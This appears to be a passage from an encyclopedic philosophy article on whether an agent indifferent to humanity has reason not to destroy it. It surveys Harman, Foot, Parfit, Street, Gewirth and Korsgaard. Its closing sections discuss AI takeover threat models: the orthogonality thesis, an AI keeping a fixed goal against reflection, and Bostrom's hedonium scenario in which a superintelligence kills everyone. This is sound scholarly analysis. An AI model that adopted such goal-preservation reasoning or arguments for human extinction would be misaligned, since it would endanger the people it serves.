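The test does not account for a student who says that it would be wrong of the Martians to harm us even though they have no reason not to. Harman acknowledges that he assumes a link between morality and reasons, but he also raises it with the students by asking in a follow-up question whether an act can be wrong if the agent has no reason to avoid it. A student who says "I guess not" may have been a relativist all along, or may only have found the question hard to answer. Harman gives no figures for how many students answered each way.

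Stephen Stich raised a more general doubt in *What Is Harman Style Relativism*. He complained that Harman had said too little about how to assign truth conditions to moral judgements for anyone to tell whether an untrained person agrees with him. Harman replies that people can judge motion without knowing that all motion is relative to something. This may show that people can make relative judgements without realising it, but the students' answers are still weak evidence that their moral judgements are relative.

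### Lomasky on pointless judgements

Loren Lomasky, in *Harman's Moral Relativism* (1979), accepts that there is something odd about telling a remorseless killer that he ought not to kill, but offers the simpler explanation that telling him will do no good.

Lomasky discusses another of Harman's examples, a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who has orders to kill a bank manager called Ortcutt. He contrasts this man with a car that has hit a pedestrian. Telling the car that it ought not to have done so makes no sense, because a car cannot respond to reasons of any kind. But if we told the gangster that he had a job to do and ought to go and kill Ortcutt, he would understand and probably agree. Lomasky argues that if that judgement makes sense, its denial does too.

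He adds that the denial can even be useful when we are talking to someone else. Suppose a man hates murder but also thinks people should keep their promises, including a contract to kill. If he respects our opinion, there is a point in telling him that the gangster ought not to kill Ortcutt.

Harman could reply that "you ought to kill Ortcutt" makes sense only relative to the gangster's own motives, and that its denial, relative to those motives, is meaningful but false. Lomasky considers a similar reply and objects that it would beg the question. At this stage Harman is using our sense of what sounds odd to support his theory, so he cannot use the theory to explain away contrary evidence. This objection seems right, though it shows only that the oddity does not establish relativism.

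On Lomasky's account, we can say that the agent in the standard case ought not to kill everyone, however little it cares. He makes an exception for beings that cannot grasp moral considerations at all, such as a man with brain damage who strokes a child's hair without any idea that this might be frightening. A well-informed destroyer presumably knows what we mean by "wrong", so the exception does not cover it. But Lomasky defends the judgement by denying that it implies anything about the agent's reasons, so he has not shown that the agent has a reason to refrain.

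Lomasky also criticises Harman's account of where moral rules come from. Harman thinks we have a strong duty not to harm others and only a weak duty to help them because rich and strong people would accept no more than that in a bargain. Lomasky cites Christopher New's objection that a strong but poor person would gain little from a rule against harm, since he does not fear his rich, weak neighbours and could take what they own. A destroyer that wants our metal would have no more reason to accept this bargain than Gauthier's.

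### Rules that apply without giving reasons

Foot gives the answer missing from Harman's classroom when she compares morality with etiquette. On her account, an act can be wrong even for an agent that has no reason to avoid it.

She compares our sense that morality is inescapable to feeling as if we are falling when we are not moving downwards. We can likewise feel that we have to do what is right without being under any special kind of necessity.

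Foot does not think that this would destroy morality, because many people care about the things it protects. Someone who wants other people to be well, and not merely to look charitable, has an excellent reason to help them. She argues that Kant overlooked this possibility because he believed that all motives except respect for the moral law are ultimately desires for one's own pleasure or happiness.

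On Foot's account, we can say that the destroyer ought to care, and this may be true. But this is another moral "ought", and it would give the agent no more reason than the others do. Foot can therefore condemn the agent without qualification, but she cannot accuse it of ignoring a reason it has.

This way of securing the verdict may not cover every destroyer. The club's rules still apply to Foot's member who is resigning tomorrow, but not to someone who never joined. Harman's visitors may be more like the second person, because they did not grow up among people who teach morality, as a human destroyer did. Foot could answer that moral rules are about how to treat people, so they cover anyone able to harm a person, as a country's traffic laws cover foreign drivers. That is plausible, but the visitors may have their own code that covers us in the same way and requires our removal. We would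 then need to explain why our code, and not theirs, settles what is wrong. Because each code would cover both groups, the explanation would have to appeal to what morality is for.

Foot later gave up this position, revising her views on whether moral judgements necessarily supply reasons (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Philippa Foot*, 2018). A chapter summary published by Oxford University Press describes her argument that reasons need not depend on desires. Someone may give up smoking, for example, simply because they recognise that everyone has a reason to be concerned about their own future.

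### Reasons that do not depend on desire

Derek Parfit defended this kind of view at length in *On What Matters* (2011), and T. M. Scanlon also holds that some reasons do not depend on what the agent wants. Kirchin (2017) explains in *Reading Parfit* that Parfit treats the idea of a reason as fundamental, so we can illustrate it but not define it in other terms. Parfit calls theories "subjective" if they make our reasons depend on our desires, including those we would have if we knew more, and "objective" if they make them depend on facts about what we might do.

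On an objective theory, the fact that an act would kill eight billion people can count against it whether or not the agent cares. The agent in the standard case therefore has a very strong reason to refrain, and its indifference is a failure to respond to that reason. Williams demands a route from the agent's existing motives to a motive to refrain. Parfit can reject this demand because he takes a reason to be something that counts in favour of an act, which need not depend on what would motivate anyone.

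Parfit argues that subjectivism risks being trivial. If "I have most reason to do this" just means "this would best fulfil my informed desires", then subjectivists claim only that what would best fulfil my informed desires would best fulfil my informed desires. They can avoid this by using "reason" in Parfit's sense and making the substantive claim that only desires provide reasons. But then, he argues, they must accept that a person who wants to suffer agony for its own sake has most reason to do so.

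Parfit's best-known example of such a preference is a man who dislikes pain as much as anyone else but does not care about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over mild discomfort on Wednesday. He has his facts right, but Parfit thinks the man obviously has a reason to avoid the agony.

Many people find this convincing, though Williams has already accepted a similar conclusion about the man who does not care about what he needs. The standard case also requires a further step, because someone might agree that my agony gives me a reason to avoid it, whatever I want, and still deny that a stranger's agony gives me one. To show that the destroyer has a reason to refrain, Parfit needs reasons that depend on neither the agent's desires nor its own good.

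Those who believe in objective reasons have to accept that an agent could know every ordinary fact, reason consistently, and still miss the most important consideration. They also have to accept that these reasons might not favour sparing humanity. If we have most reason to do whatever brings about the most good, and Roger Crisp's pessimism about the future is correct, the world-exploder may have most reason to go ahead. An objective theory can give a prohibition authority over an agent that does not care only if the prohibition is sound.

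### The ideally coherent Caligula

Sharon Street accepts the conclusion Parfit finds incredible. On her view, which Guardo sets out in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, something is a reason for an agent if the judgement that it is a reason survives scrutiny from the standpoint of the agent's other judgements about reasons. Suppose the Roman emperor Caligula judges that he has conclusive reason to torture people for fun, and this judgement fits perfectly with everything else he values. Street accepts that he would then have conclusive reason to torture them. She calls such agents ideally coherent eccentrics.

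Agents can still be wrong about their reasons. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* gives two examples based on Street's. A woman who judges that she must get to Rome immediately has a reason to take a plane even if she does not realise that flying is the only way. Someone who wants a bowl of chilli but is allergic to the nuts in it has conclusive reason not to eat it, because her judgement that she should live a long and healthy life is much more deeply held. The historical Caligula may well have made one of these mistakes, and any human being who plans to kill everyone may be making one too. Street thinks people have similar reasons because they share a human nature, so the exceptions are likely to be very unusual people or beings of another kind.

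The same paper describes two familiar complaints about views like Street's. One is that they create too many reasons, such as Caligula's reason to torture. The other is that they create too few, because a man who could save a drowning child without sacrificing anything might have no reason to do so if he did not judge that he had one. An agent that kills everyone for pleasure resembles Caligula, while one that kills us to get metal and does not mind our deaths resembles the man who could save the child.

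Street's reply about Caligula reportedly separates strictly moral reasons from reasons overall. The only account of it at hand is a reader's comment under the blog post *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home*, which is weak evidence. The commenter sensibly objects that Caligula, or aliens who hunt humans for sport, would not be morally good, whatever anyone's attitudes were. If so, some moral truths do not depend on anyone's standpoint, even if all reasons do. Someone who accepted this could morally condemn the destroyer, much as Foot did, and still agree with Street that the destroyer has no reason to refrain.

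Street's main argument against independent reasons begins with evolution, which has strongly influenced what people value. Our ancestors were more likely to leave descendants if they cared about their own survival and their children's. Parfit and others who believe in independent truths about reasons must explain how those truths relate to evolution. If they are unrelated, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for our values to match the truth. Parfit could answer that evolution favoured people who could detect the truth, but that is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks a simpler one is better. On the simpler hypothesis, these values spread because they led people to behave in ways that helped them reproduce, whether or not the values were true. Parfit prefers the idea that natural selection made humans good at responding to reasons, as it made cheetahs fast.

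Street dismisses the possibility that we know almost nothing about what we have reason to do, but Guardo points out that this could be true even if it is unwelcome. He also notes that her argument relies on standards for what to believe, such as a preference for simpler explanations. Since Street thinks that reasons for belief also depend on the believer's standpoint, someone with strange enough standards would have no reason to accept her conclusion. Guardo does not consider this a serious problem, because real philosophers share those standards. It is still a drawback of the view, because an agent that placed no value on evidence might have no more reason to believe that humans suffer than to care that they do.

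### Whether intuitions can settle the matter

Most people feel strongly that Caligula and the Martians have a reason to stop. They may feel this because they think the killing is terrible, know that they themselves have every reason to prevent it, and find it hard to believe that anyone could not care at all. Williams, Foot and Street can accept all three points and still deny that the agent has a reason to refrain.

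The details of a case also affect our reactions. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) recounts Street's point that if the man's indifference ends when Tuesday begins, his earlier self is effectively at war with his later one, plotting to make sure it suffers. When we sense that something has gone wrong, we may be reacting to this conflict and not to his neglect of an independent reason. The ideally coherent Caligula has no such conflict, but he is much harder to imagine. Any tyrant we can picture is vain, frightened or confused, so we may be judging a tyrant of that kind instead of the coherent Caligula.

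The intuitions on the other side are no more secure. Harman finds it odd to say that beings who do not care about us ought to leave us alone, but Lomasky can explain this by the futility of telling them so. Parfit could use the same explanation for any reluctance to say that they have a reason, because we usually mention people's reasons in the hope of influencing what they do. So each side can explain the appeal of the other's view without accepting it. Parfit's followers still have to explain how we could know about reasons that a perfectly informed and consistent agent might never recognise, while Street's have to accept that Caligula has conclusive reason to torture his victims.

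## Arguments that rational agency itself forbids the act

Parfit and Street disagree about whether the ideally coherent Caligula has a reason to stop torturing people, but both allow that he could want to torture them without contradicting himself. Some philosophers in Kant's tradition deny this, and try to show that an agent who destroys other agents contradicts itself, whatever it wants. If they succeed, they can show that a prohibition on omnicide has authority over the agent in the standard case without relying on the agent's sympathies, as Hume does, or on truths about reasons that hold independently of all agents, as Parfit does. Guardo notes that Korsgaard, for example, thinks judgements about reasons depend on the agent's point of view, but that some moral judgements are true from every possible point of view.

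Kant's Formula of Universal Law tests the particular maxim an agent acts on, and some agents who would destroy humanity act on maxims that pass. Alan Gewirth and Christine Korsgaard start instead from what an agent must accept in order to act at all.

### Gewirth's argument from needs to rights

Gewirth, an American philosopher, set out his argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He thinks all action is voluntary, because the agent controls it by unforced choice, and purposive, because the agent does it for the sake of something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains that agents must regard their purposes as good, but only in the sense of being worth achieving by their own standards, as a burglar regards stealing your television.

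Agents have very different purposes, but Gewirth thinks they all need freedom and well-being. Freedom is the ability to control one's behaviour by informed and unforced choice. Well-being covers whatever else successful action generally requires, from life, health and food to education and income. A mountaineer and a tomato grower need different skills, but neither will get far if someone kills them or locks them up. From the agent's own point of view, the argument runs:

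1. I act for a purpose that I regard as good.
2. I cannot achieve my purposes without freedom and well-being, so these are necessary goods for me.
3. So I must have freedom and well-being.
4. So other agents should not interfere with my having them.
5. So I have a right to them.
6. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
7. So every agent with purposes has the same right.

Gewirth concludes that we must respect other people's rights to freedom and well-being as well as our own, a requirement he calls the Principle of Generic Consistency. An agent that kills eight billion people for metal destroys their freedom and well-being while relying on its own, so it denies them a right that it has to claim for itself. The principle also requires us to help people who cannot secure these goods themselves, if we can do so without sacrificing anything comparable. This duty grows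 with an agent's power, so an agent that could do almost anything while sacrificing almost nothing would owe us a great deal of help.

Gewirth claims to prove only that every rational agent must accept line 7 or contradict itself, not that anyone has rights. He thinks no agent could have a better reason than this to respect other people's rights.

Many critics deny that needing something gives a person a right to it. A boxer who wants to win can consider it essential not to be knocked out, and do all he can to prevent it, without thinking that his opponent has a duty not to try.

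Gewirth argues that if I do not claim a right to freedom and well-being, I must think it acceptable for others to leave me without them, and I cannot think that if I regard them as indispensable. But "acceptable" is ambiguous. The boxer finds a knockout unacceptable in the sense that he will fight to avoid it, but he accepts that his opponent would do nothing wrong by knocking him out. Someone who never thinks in terms of right and wrong can resist others without having any view about what they are permitted to do to him.

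The move from my right to everyone's is also controversial. Gewirth calls the right in line 5 "prudential", because the agent claims it only to protect its own interests, and says that it becomes a moral right when the agent extends it to everyone. If being an agent is enough to give me a right, it is enough to give you one, but the right I must grant you is only as strong as the one I claimed. If I meant only that, from the standpoint of my interests, others should leave me alone, then I must admit only that, from the standpoint of yours, others should leave you alone. A boxer can admit this about his opponent and still try to hit him, so admitting it doesn't commit me to leaving you alone.

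Gewirth therefore seems to need two senses of "right". In the first, my having a right implies that other agents have duties to me. Their rights then give me duties to them, but my needs alone do not show that I have such a right. In the second, claiming a right only expresses my needs. I can certainly make that claim, but nobody else's equivalent claim gives me a duty. Beyleveld's *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* reconstructs the argument in detail and contends that critics have misunderstood Gewirth's method. A successful defence needs one sense of "right" that supports both the step from my needs to my right and the step from other agents' rights to my duties, and it is hard to see what that would be.

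### Korsgaard on reflection and other people

Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, agrees that consistency alone can require me to admit that you have reasons of your own, but not to share them, and that our reasons could permanently conflict. She tries to show that I must share your reasons by arguing that reasons are not private.

Her argument begins with self-consciousness. She thinks other animals simply act on their desires, while we can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. To answer, we need a principle for choosing between desires, and the principle we choose reflects how we see ourselves. She calls this self-conception a practical identity, meaning a description under which we value ourselves, such as being someone's friend or a member of a religion. An identity creates obligations by ruling out certain actions, as when people say they couldn't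 live with themselves if they did something.

This does not yet commit anyone to morality. As Korsgaard points out, someone could see herself as the steward of her own interests and be an egoist, or as the slave of her passions and follow whichever desire came along. The rest of the argument is meant to rule this out. In outline:

1. A reflective agent can act on a desire only if it takes the desire to be a reason.
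2. It can do this only if it has some practical identity.
3. It needs a practical identity because it is a reflective being.
4. So for any of its identities to give it reasons, it must value itself as a reflective being.
5. Reasons are public, so it must also treat other reflective beings' reasons as having a claim on it.
6. So it must value other reflective beings too.

Korsgaard follows Kant in calling this reflective nature our "humanity", but her argument doesn't depend on biology. She expects alien scientists to share our most general ideas of what is right and good, because they too must have asked themselves what they ought to believe.

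On line 4, Brown (2013) explains that a person can give up any particular identity, perhaps because she stops caring about it or it conflicts with another. But if she gave up all of them, she would have no reason to do one thing instead of another. Korsgaard concludes that our nature as beings who need such identities, which lies behind all of them, must itself matter to us.

For line 5, Korsgaard draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there could not be a language that only one person could understand. A word has a meaning only if someone can use it wrongly, so there must be a rule that one party lays down and another can disobey. She argues that reasons work the same way. She then imagines that you are tormenting a stranger, who asks how you would like it if someone did that to you. You realise that you would resent it as well as dislike it, because you would think the other person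 had an obligation to stop. You would think so because you are a person, and the stranger is a person too.

Korsgaard's comparison with language supports less than she needs. It suggests that other people must be able to understand my reasons, but a destroyer can explain why it wants our metal. And on her account, the two parties to a reason can be the reflecting and acting parts of one mind. She adds that people often reason together, as when a student and a teacher settle on a time to meet. But two enemy generals can settle on a time to exchange prisoners without either seeing any value in the other's victory. Brown similarly accepts that hearing his name makes him take notice, but denies that people can make themselves ends for him just by speaking.

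Korsgaard concedes that the stranger's question would fail if you could answer that such treatment would be terrible for you, but that you are you. She thinks nobody can really answer this way, because anyone who understands the words has already acknowledged that the speaker is someone. That seems too quick, since a sadist understands that someone is begging him to stop and may enjoy himself more because of it.

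### Cohen's Mafioso

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen, one of the commentators in the 1996 book version of the lectures, attacked Korsgaard's link between obligation and identity. He imagined an idealised Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour rather than the Golden Rule. When he has to do something hideous and is tempted to back out, he steels himself because he feels he would otherwise lose his identity. On Korsgaard's account, he therefore seems obliged to do it. An agent that saw itself as humanity's executioner would betray that identity by sparing us, so it would likewise seem obliged to kill us all.

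Korsgaard replied that the Mafioso's obligation is real in a sense, because he endorses it, but that he has stopped reflecting too soon. If he asked why being strong and honourable matters, he would find that it matters only because he values his own humanity. If the rest of her argument works, he would then have to value everyone's humanity and give up crime. *Deep Reflection* (2016) defends her by attributing immoral acts to inadequate reflection. According to *The Mafioso Case* (2009), immoralists are not fully autonomous, because proper reflection requires relating to other people as equals.

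This reply may be fair to the Mafioso, who has perhaps never questioned his code, but the agent in the standard case may have questioned everything. Whether further reflection would lead it to value us depends on whether reasons are public, so the reply is no stronger than that part of Korsgaard's argument. We could instead say that reflection is not "proper" until the agent treats others as equals, but that would assume what we set out to prove.

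Even if the agent did come to value humanity, it might still have an obligation to destroy us. In a note to her lectures, Korsgaard says that moral obligations do not cancel those that come from less fundamental identities and need not always override them. She does not explain how to resolve such conflicts. The agent might therefore have a reason to spare us, but it would be unclear whether that reason outweighs its obligation to destroy us.

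Cohen also thought that Korsgaard exaggerates how often wrongdoing threatens a person's identity. In a passage that the blogger Downing quotes, he says that he could still be fully himself if he gave nothing to distant dying people who trouble his conscience. He might even think such selfishness typical of him. Likewise, an agent that hates humanity could kill everyone without losing its sense of who it is, since hatred may be its most constant trait.

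### Why be an agent at all?

Korsgaard's theory is a form of constitutivism, which tries to derive the requirements of reason and morality from what makes something an agent. In *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, Ferrero (2009) explains that constitutivists have to show both that these requirements follow from the nature of agency and that we cannot avoid being agents. In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) argues that agency is as optional as playing a game.

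Someone who ignores the rules of chess is not playing chess, but this is a problem for him only if he has a reason to play. Suppose Korsgaard proves that every agent must have a certain aim, such as making oneself into a unified self. Enoch imagines someone replying that he is happy to be a "shmagent", a being very similar to an agent but without that aim. If Korsgaard tells him that his movements do not count as actions, he will call them "shmactions" and carry on. To change his mind, she would have to give him a reason to be an agent, and she cannot get that reason from the nature of agency. Appealing to some wider activity that includes both agents and shmagents would not help either, since he could be indifferent to that as well.

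Ferrero replies that agency is unlike chess, which we can stop playing while we decide whether to play. Deciding whether to be an agent involves weighing reasons, which is already acting as an agent. So a shmagent who asks for a reason is taking part in the activity he claims to stand outside. A being that is indifferent to reasons can exist, but it doesn't ask for any, so it raises no challenge.

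This is a good reply to someone who wants to argue, but being unable to stop doing something is not obviously a reason to do it well. A prisoner whose guards force him to play chess all day may see no point in trying to win. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* holds instead that the nature of agency can give agents reasons even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. Similarly, a man who had no reason to become a father may have excellent reasons to look after his child. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) also considers the objection overrated, and suggests that both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's standards comes from.

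For omnicide, it matters more how much we include in the idea of agency. Ferrero means the ability to guide one's conduct by reasons and to exchange reasons with others, and he does not try to derive moral rules from this. A destroyer can have that ability, since it weighs evidence, chooses means and could tell us why it is killing us. If agency requires only this, the destroyer cannot easily escape it, but nothing yet forbids the killing. The killing is forbidden if agency also requires respect for other agents, but then the destroyer can be content to be a "shmagent", which lacks that respect but plans just as well and kills just as many people. Constitutivists need to show that anyone who can act on and exchange reasons is thereby committed to respecting other agents, and so far neither Gewirth nor Korsgaard seems to have done so.

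### An agent that nobody can hinder

An invulnerable agent can accept line 2 of Gewirth's argument, that it needs freedom and well-being, but it disputes line 4, the claim that others should not interfere. Human beings have a use for that claim because others might interfere with them. This agent will keep its freedom and well-being whatever anyone thinks, so it doesn't need to claim anything from us.

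Gewirth could say that line 4 also covers imaginary cases. The agent would presumably hate to lose its freedom to a stronger rival, even if it knows no such rival exists. But it can hate this without thinking the rival would have a duty to hold back. It may see the loss as an unfortunate defeat in a contest, much as the boxer sees losing a fight.

The agent's strength makes no difference to Korsgaard's first four lines, since a being that nobody can hurt still has to decide which of its desires to act on. The agent attacks line 5 instead. Asked how it would like to be destroyed for metal, it can say that it would dislike this very much but would not resent it, because it expects everyone to take whatever they can. Korsgaard argues that if you make yourself "a law to others" just because you are a person, then others are a law to you, but this agent has never made itself a law to anyone.

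### An agent that does not count humans as its kind

A well-informed agent knows that humans make choices and have purposes, so it cannot deny that we are agents in Gewirth's sense. It has to dispute line 6 and claim that its right depends on being a superior kind of agent.

Human killers have often drawn similar boundaries. *Seeing the Good* (Gervais, 2024) discusses what Susan Opotow calls moral exclusion, which is seeing others as outside the boundary within which moral rules apply. People who exclude others in this way may sincerely accept a rule against killing, and they need not hate their victims. They may regard their victims as harmless or useful, but inferior.

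Gewirth answered that if the agent has its right only because it is superior, it would lose the right if it lost its superiority. But it would still have purposes and need freedom and well-being to achieve them, so by lines 2 to 5 it would still have to claim the right. So the right cannot depend on superiority. This argument works against an agent that claims a right on the basis of its needs and then tries to keep the right to itself, but not against one that never claimed a right.

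An agent that excludes humans in this way rejects line 5 of Korsgaard's argument, because it thinks that our reasons have no claim on it. Korsgaard thinks that animals can obligate us too, because we learn from an animal's cry that there is a reason to change its condition. On her view, the agent would therefore owe us something even if it regarded us as mere animals. It might try to avoid hearing any cries by killing everyone in their sleep, but she could fairly answer that it knows what we would say if we woke up.

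Gervais worries that Korsgaard's later work encourages exclusion by tying moral and rational action so closely to being a person. A superior agent could observe how often humans act against their own principles and conclude that we hardly count as persons. Korsgaard's best reply is that personhood depends on the ability to reflect, however badly someone uses it.

### An agent that gives no value to its own existence

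An agent that wants to die with everyone else must still accept line 2 of Gewirth's argument, where well-being includes staying alive, because it needs to stay alive until it has finished. Ferrero makes a similar point about suicide, which a person can carry out deliberately only by remaining a rational agent long enough to do it. Suppose the destroyer plans to kill everyone at noon. If needing something gives an agent a right to it, the destroyer has to claim a right to life and freedom until noon. Everyone else can then claim the same right for as long as they have purposes, and most people have purposes that extend past noon. So if Gewirth's argument works for other agents, it also works for one that is willing to die, even though that willingness can help an agent pass Kant's Formula of Universal Law.

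The agent may dispute line 4 of Korsgaard's argument. To do so, it has to think that reflective beings, itself included, are worthless and that only getting rid of them matters. Wanting to die is not enough, because Korsgaard accepts that people may value who they are so highly that they would rather die than betray it. She would call the agent's position incoherent because, as *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy’s Objective Value* explains, she thinks that rational beings confer value on the projects they take up, so an agent that considers its project important must consider itself important. But something can confer value without having value itself, just as a promise creates a debt without being one, so the agent can regard itself as a tool for a worthwhile job.

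It can also easily answer the stranger's question. If its victims ask how it would like someone to kill it, it can truthfully say it would be delighted. They should ask instead how it would like someone to override what it cares about most, for example by taking away its weapon. An agent that kills from hatred might be furious without thinking the thief had done wrong. R. N. Smart's world-exploder, who wants to end suffering, would probably think the theft was wrong. He then has to explain why other people should not override his convictions when he overrides theirs.

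The world-exploder might answer that he is killing people because he values them. Gervais points out that two people can share a practical identity and draw opposite conclusions from it, as when one mother vaccinates her child and another refuses, each in order to be a good parent. By her own account, Korsgaard says little in her lectures about which obligations we have. She would need something more specific, such as Kant's Formula of Humanity, to show the world-exploder that he cannot value people by killing them against their will.

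## What a prohibition does when the agent ignores it

Suppose one of these arguments succeeds. Then killing everyone is wrong, and the agent in the standard case has a conclusive reason not to do it, whatever it wants. The agent might still do it, either because it never accepts the argument or because it accepts the argument fully and acts against it, as smokers do when they agree that they ought to stop but keep smoking. So we need to ask whether accepting a moral judgement would move the agent at all and, if it would not, what use the prohibition is to everyone else.

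### Judging an act wrong and being moved

People usually behave differently once they change their minds about right and wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives the example of Jones, who thinks abortion is wrong and protests outside a clinic. If Thomson convinces her that it is permissible, we expect her to stop protesting. Motivational internalists explain this by claiming that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without feeling at least some motivation to avoid it. Externalists think the judgement moves people only if they also have a suitable desire, such as sympathy or a wish to be moral, which most people happen to have. (This dispute is about moral judgements, whereas Williams's theory of internal reasons is about which reasons an agent has.)

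The two sides disagree about the amoralist, a clear-headed person who calls an act wrong and does not care. A destroyer might say that killing everyone is wrong and that it will do it anyway. Externalists can accept that it understands and means what it says. Internalists reply that the destroyer either does not understand the word "wrong" or does not mean it. R. M. Hare suggested that such people use moral words in inverted commas, like an unrepentant criminal who, hoping for a shorter sentence, tells the judge he knows he did "wrong".

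That diagnosis does not fit everyone. Suppose a woman spends 20 years helping the sick and poor because she thinks she ought to. She then decides she has done enough and loses all motivation, though she still thinks she ought to continue. She isn't depressed, and she has surely not forgotten what "ought" means. Some internalists have therefore weakened their claim to require only that the same judgement once moved her, or that such judgements generally move people in her community. On the community version, a human destroyer could sincerely judge omnicide wrong and feel nothing, but a destroyer from another planet could do so only if moral judgements generally moved its own kind.

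Adina Roskies offers medical evidence against internalism. Patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, part of the front of the brain, can reason normally about moral questions but often fail to act on their conclusions. They also lack the usual skin response to emotionally charged stimuli, which Roskies takes as a sign that they have no motivation. Her critics reply that these patients lack moral concepts, or use moral words only to report what other people call right or wrong. The skin response is also a rather indirect measure of motivation.

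Whether externalists or internalists are right makes little difference to humanity's survival. If externalists are right, the destroyer can judge its act wrong and feel no reluctance. If internalists are right, a destroyer that feels no reluctance has not sincerely judged its act wrong, but it will still destroy humanity. One that does make the judgement will feel some reluctance, which a stronger desire can outweigh. J. L. Mackie read Plato as holding the much stronger view that knowledge of the good overcomes every contrary desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers uniformly reject this view.

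### Whether intelligence would bring restraint

Some people still hope that a sufficiently intelligent agent would see that it should spare us and would do so. This hope has become important in the debate over advanced AI. Nick Bostrom argued against it in 2012 with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. A brilliant machine could have making paperclips as its only final goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for moving from this claim about what is possible to the claim that hostile AI is likely, but the standard case requires only that hostile AI be possible.

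Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for fearing superintelligent AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI could escape our control is about general intelligence, which is like ours but greater, while the claim that intelligence can serve any goal is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving a given goal. A chess program has plenty of instrumental intelligence, but it is harmless because it only evaluates moves on the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it could win more games by seizing the electricity supply or killing its opponents.

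Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that a superintelligent Go program could think of killing everyone to improve its chances, but could not think that some things matter more than Go. They argue that an agent that can step back that far from the game should be able to step back further and ask whether winning is worth it. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may decide it would be better to let the child win.

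Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the program could consider both thoughts without accepting both. A more intelligent agent should be less likely to believe falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "matters more" means "matters more to the program", it is false that anything matters more than Go. If it means something else, such as "causes less suffering", the program can agree that sparing us matters more and still kill us, because reducing suffering is not its goal.

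Häggström also explains why an agent that reflects on its final goal would usually keep it. Suppose a machine that wants paperclips considers preserving ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and the one it has is the number of paperclips. Keeping its goal will normally lead to more paperclips, so it doesn't switch. It might switch if a stronger machine threatened to destroy every paperclip if it refused and promised to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agreed, but it would then be switching for the sake of paperclips.

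Häggström's argument shows how an agent could reflect without becoming moral, but it assumes that a very intelligent agent can have one fixed goal by which it judges everything, which humans seldom have. He suggests that our flexibility may be a symptom of confusion about what we want. He also admits that his argument is partly circular, because believers in an objective morality may deny that such fixed goals are possible. Müller and Cannon point out that people sometimes revise their goals after thinking about them, but people also sometimes think carefully and keep bad goals, so their argument needs more than the ability to reflect.

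To rely on intelligence for our safety, we would need several further assumptions. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, sets out three:

1. Moral claims can be true or false, and reason can discover which are true.
2. The true ones are good for humans if AIs apply them.
3. AIs that know about morality will base their decisions on it and not on other considerations.

If each of these independently had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be about 51 per cent.

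Hendrycks allows that AIs might become more moral, much as people, in Peter Singer's account, have gradually extended their concern from their own families and tribes to other nations and races. But he notes that not all of our moral theories would serve us well. A Kantian AI might refuse to kill us and still leave us with poor lives in a world designed for machines. John Rawls proposed choosing a society's principles without knowing what position we would occupy in it. AIs that used this test might not consider that they could be humans, just as people who use it rarely consider that they could be cows.

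The third assumption is the hardest to defend. Häggström lists a similar condition, that knowledge of objective morality would compel any sufficiently intelligent agent to act on it. He notes that philosophers dispute this and doubts that all the conditions needed to restrain such an agent hold. Ordinary internalism implies only that the agent would feel some motivation to act morally. To guarantee that it would do so, we would need the overriding force that Mackie found in Plato, or some reason to think that other motives no longer move an agent once it becomes intelligent enough. Kant thought that greater rationality brings better moral motivation, but someone who relies on this has to show that it holds for agents very different from us.

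### If the moral truth favoured extinction

Hendrycks's second assumption could fail much more badly. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they do not advocate it and add that it might happen without harming anyone. Häggström discusses a grimmer possibility from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, only pleasure and suffering matter in themselves, and a superintelligent agent would have strong moral reasons to turn as much matter as it could into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. This would kill us all, because human brains are far from the best arrangement.

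If knowing the moral truth also compelled such an agent to act on it, building one would doom us, even though this link between knowledge and action was supposed to protect us. The agent would not be ignoring a prohibition, because on this theory morality would not forbid destroying humanity.

If knowing the truth did not compel the agent to act on it, its designers might be able to choose its values, and would then have to decide between what was best for humanity and what was best overall. As a compromise, Bostrom proposes turning almost the whole accessible universe into hedonium, matter arranged to produce pleasure, but setting aside a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, where humans and other animals could flourish. Since a hundred billion other galaxies would remain, the preserve would reduce the total pleasure by only about one part in a hundred billion.

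This arrangement makes sense for people who are unsure whether hedonistic utilitarianism is true, because it gives up very little if the theory is true and saves humanity if it is false. But a convinced utilitarian has no reason to spare the Milky Way, because even though it is a tiny share of the universe, it would contain vastly more pleasure if it were full of hedonium than if it were full of people. The designers would therefore have to give the agent a limit that it could not derive from the theory, much like one of Nozick's side constraints.

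### How a prohibition guides other people

If omnicide is wrong but the agent does not care, the prohibition can still affect the actions of the billions of other people who do.

People may defend themselves against something without thinking it has done wrong, as when they fight off a lion or deflect an asteroid. Moral judgment matters more to a bystander who has to choose a side. Someone who sees a man cutting into another man's chest should stop him if he is a murderer, but not if he is a surgeon saving a patient. Likewise, a third party strong enough to protect us would need to know whether the destroyer was acting wrongly. Singer, for example, would side with sufficiently wise and fair-minded aliens rather than defend us against them.

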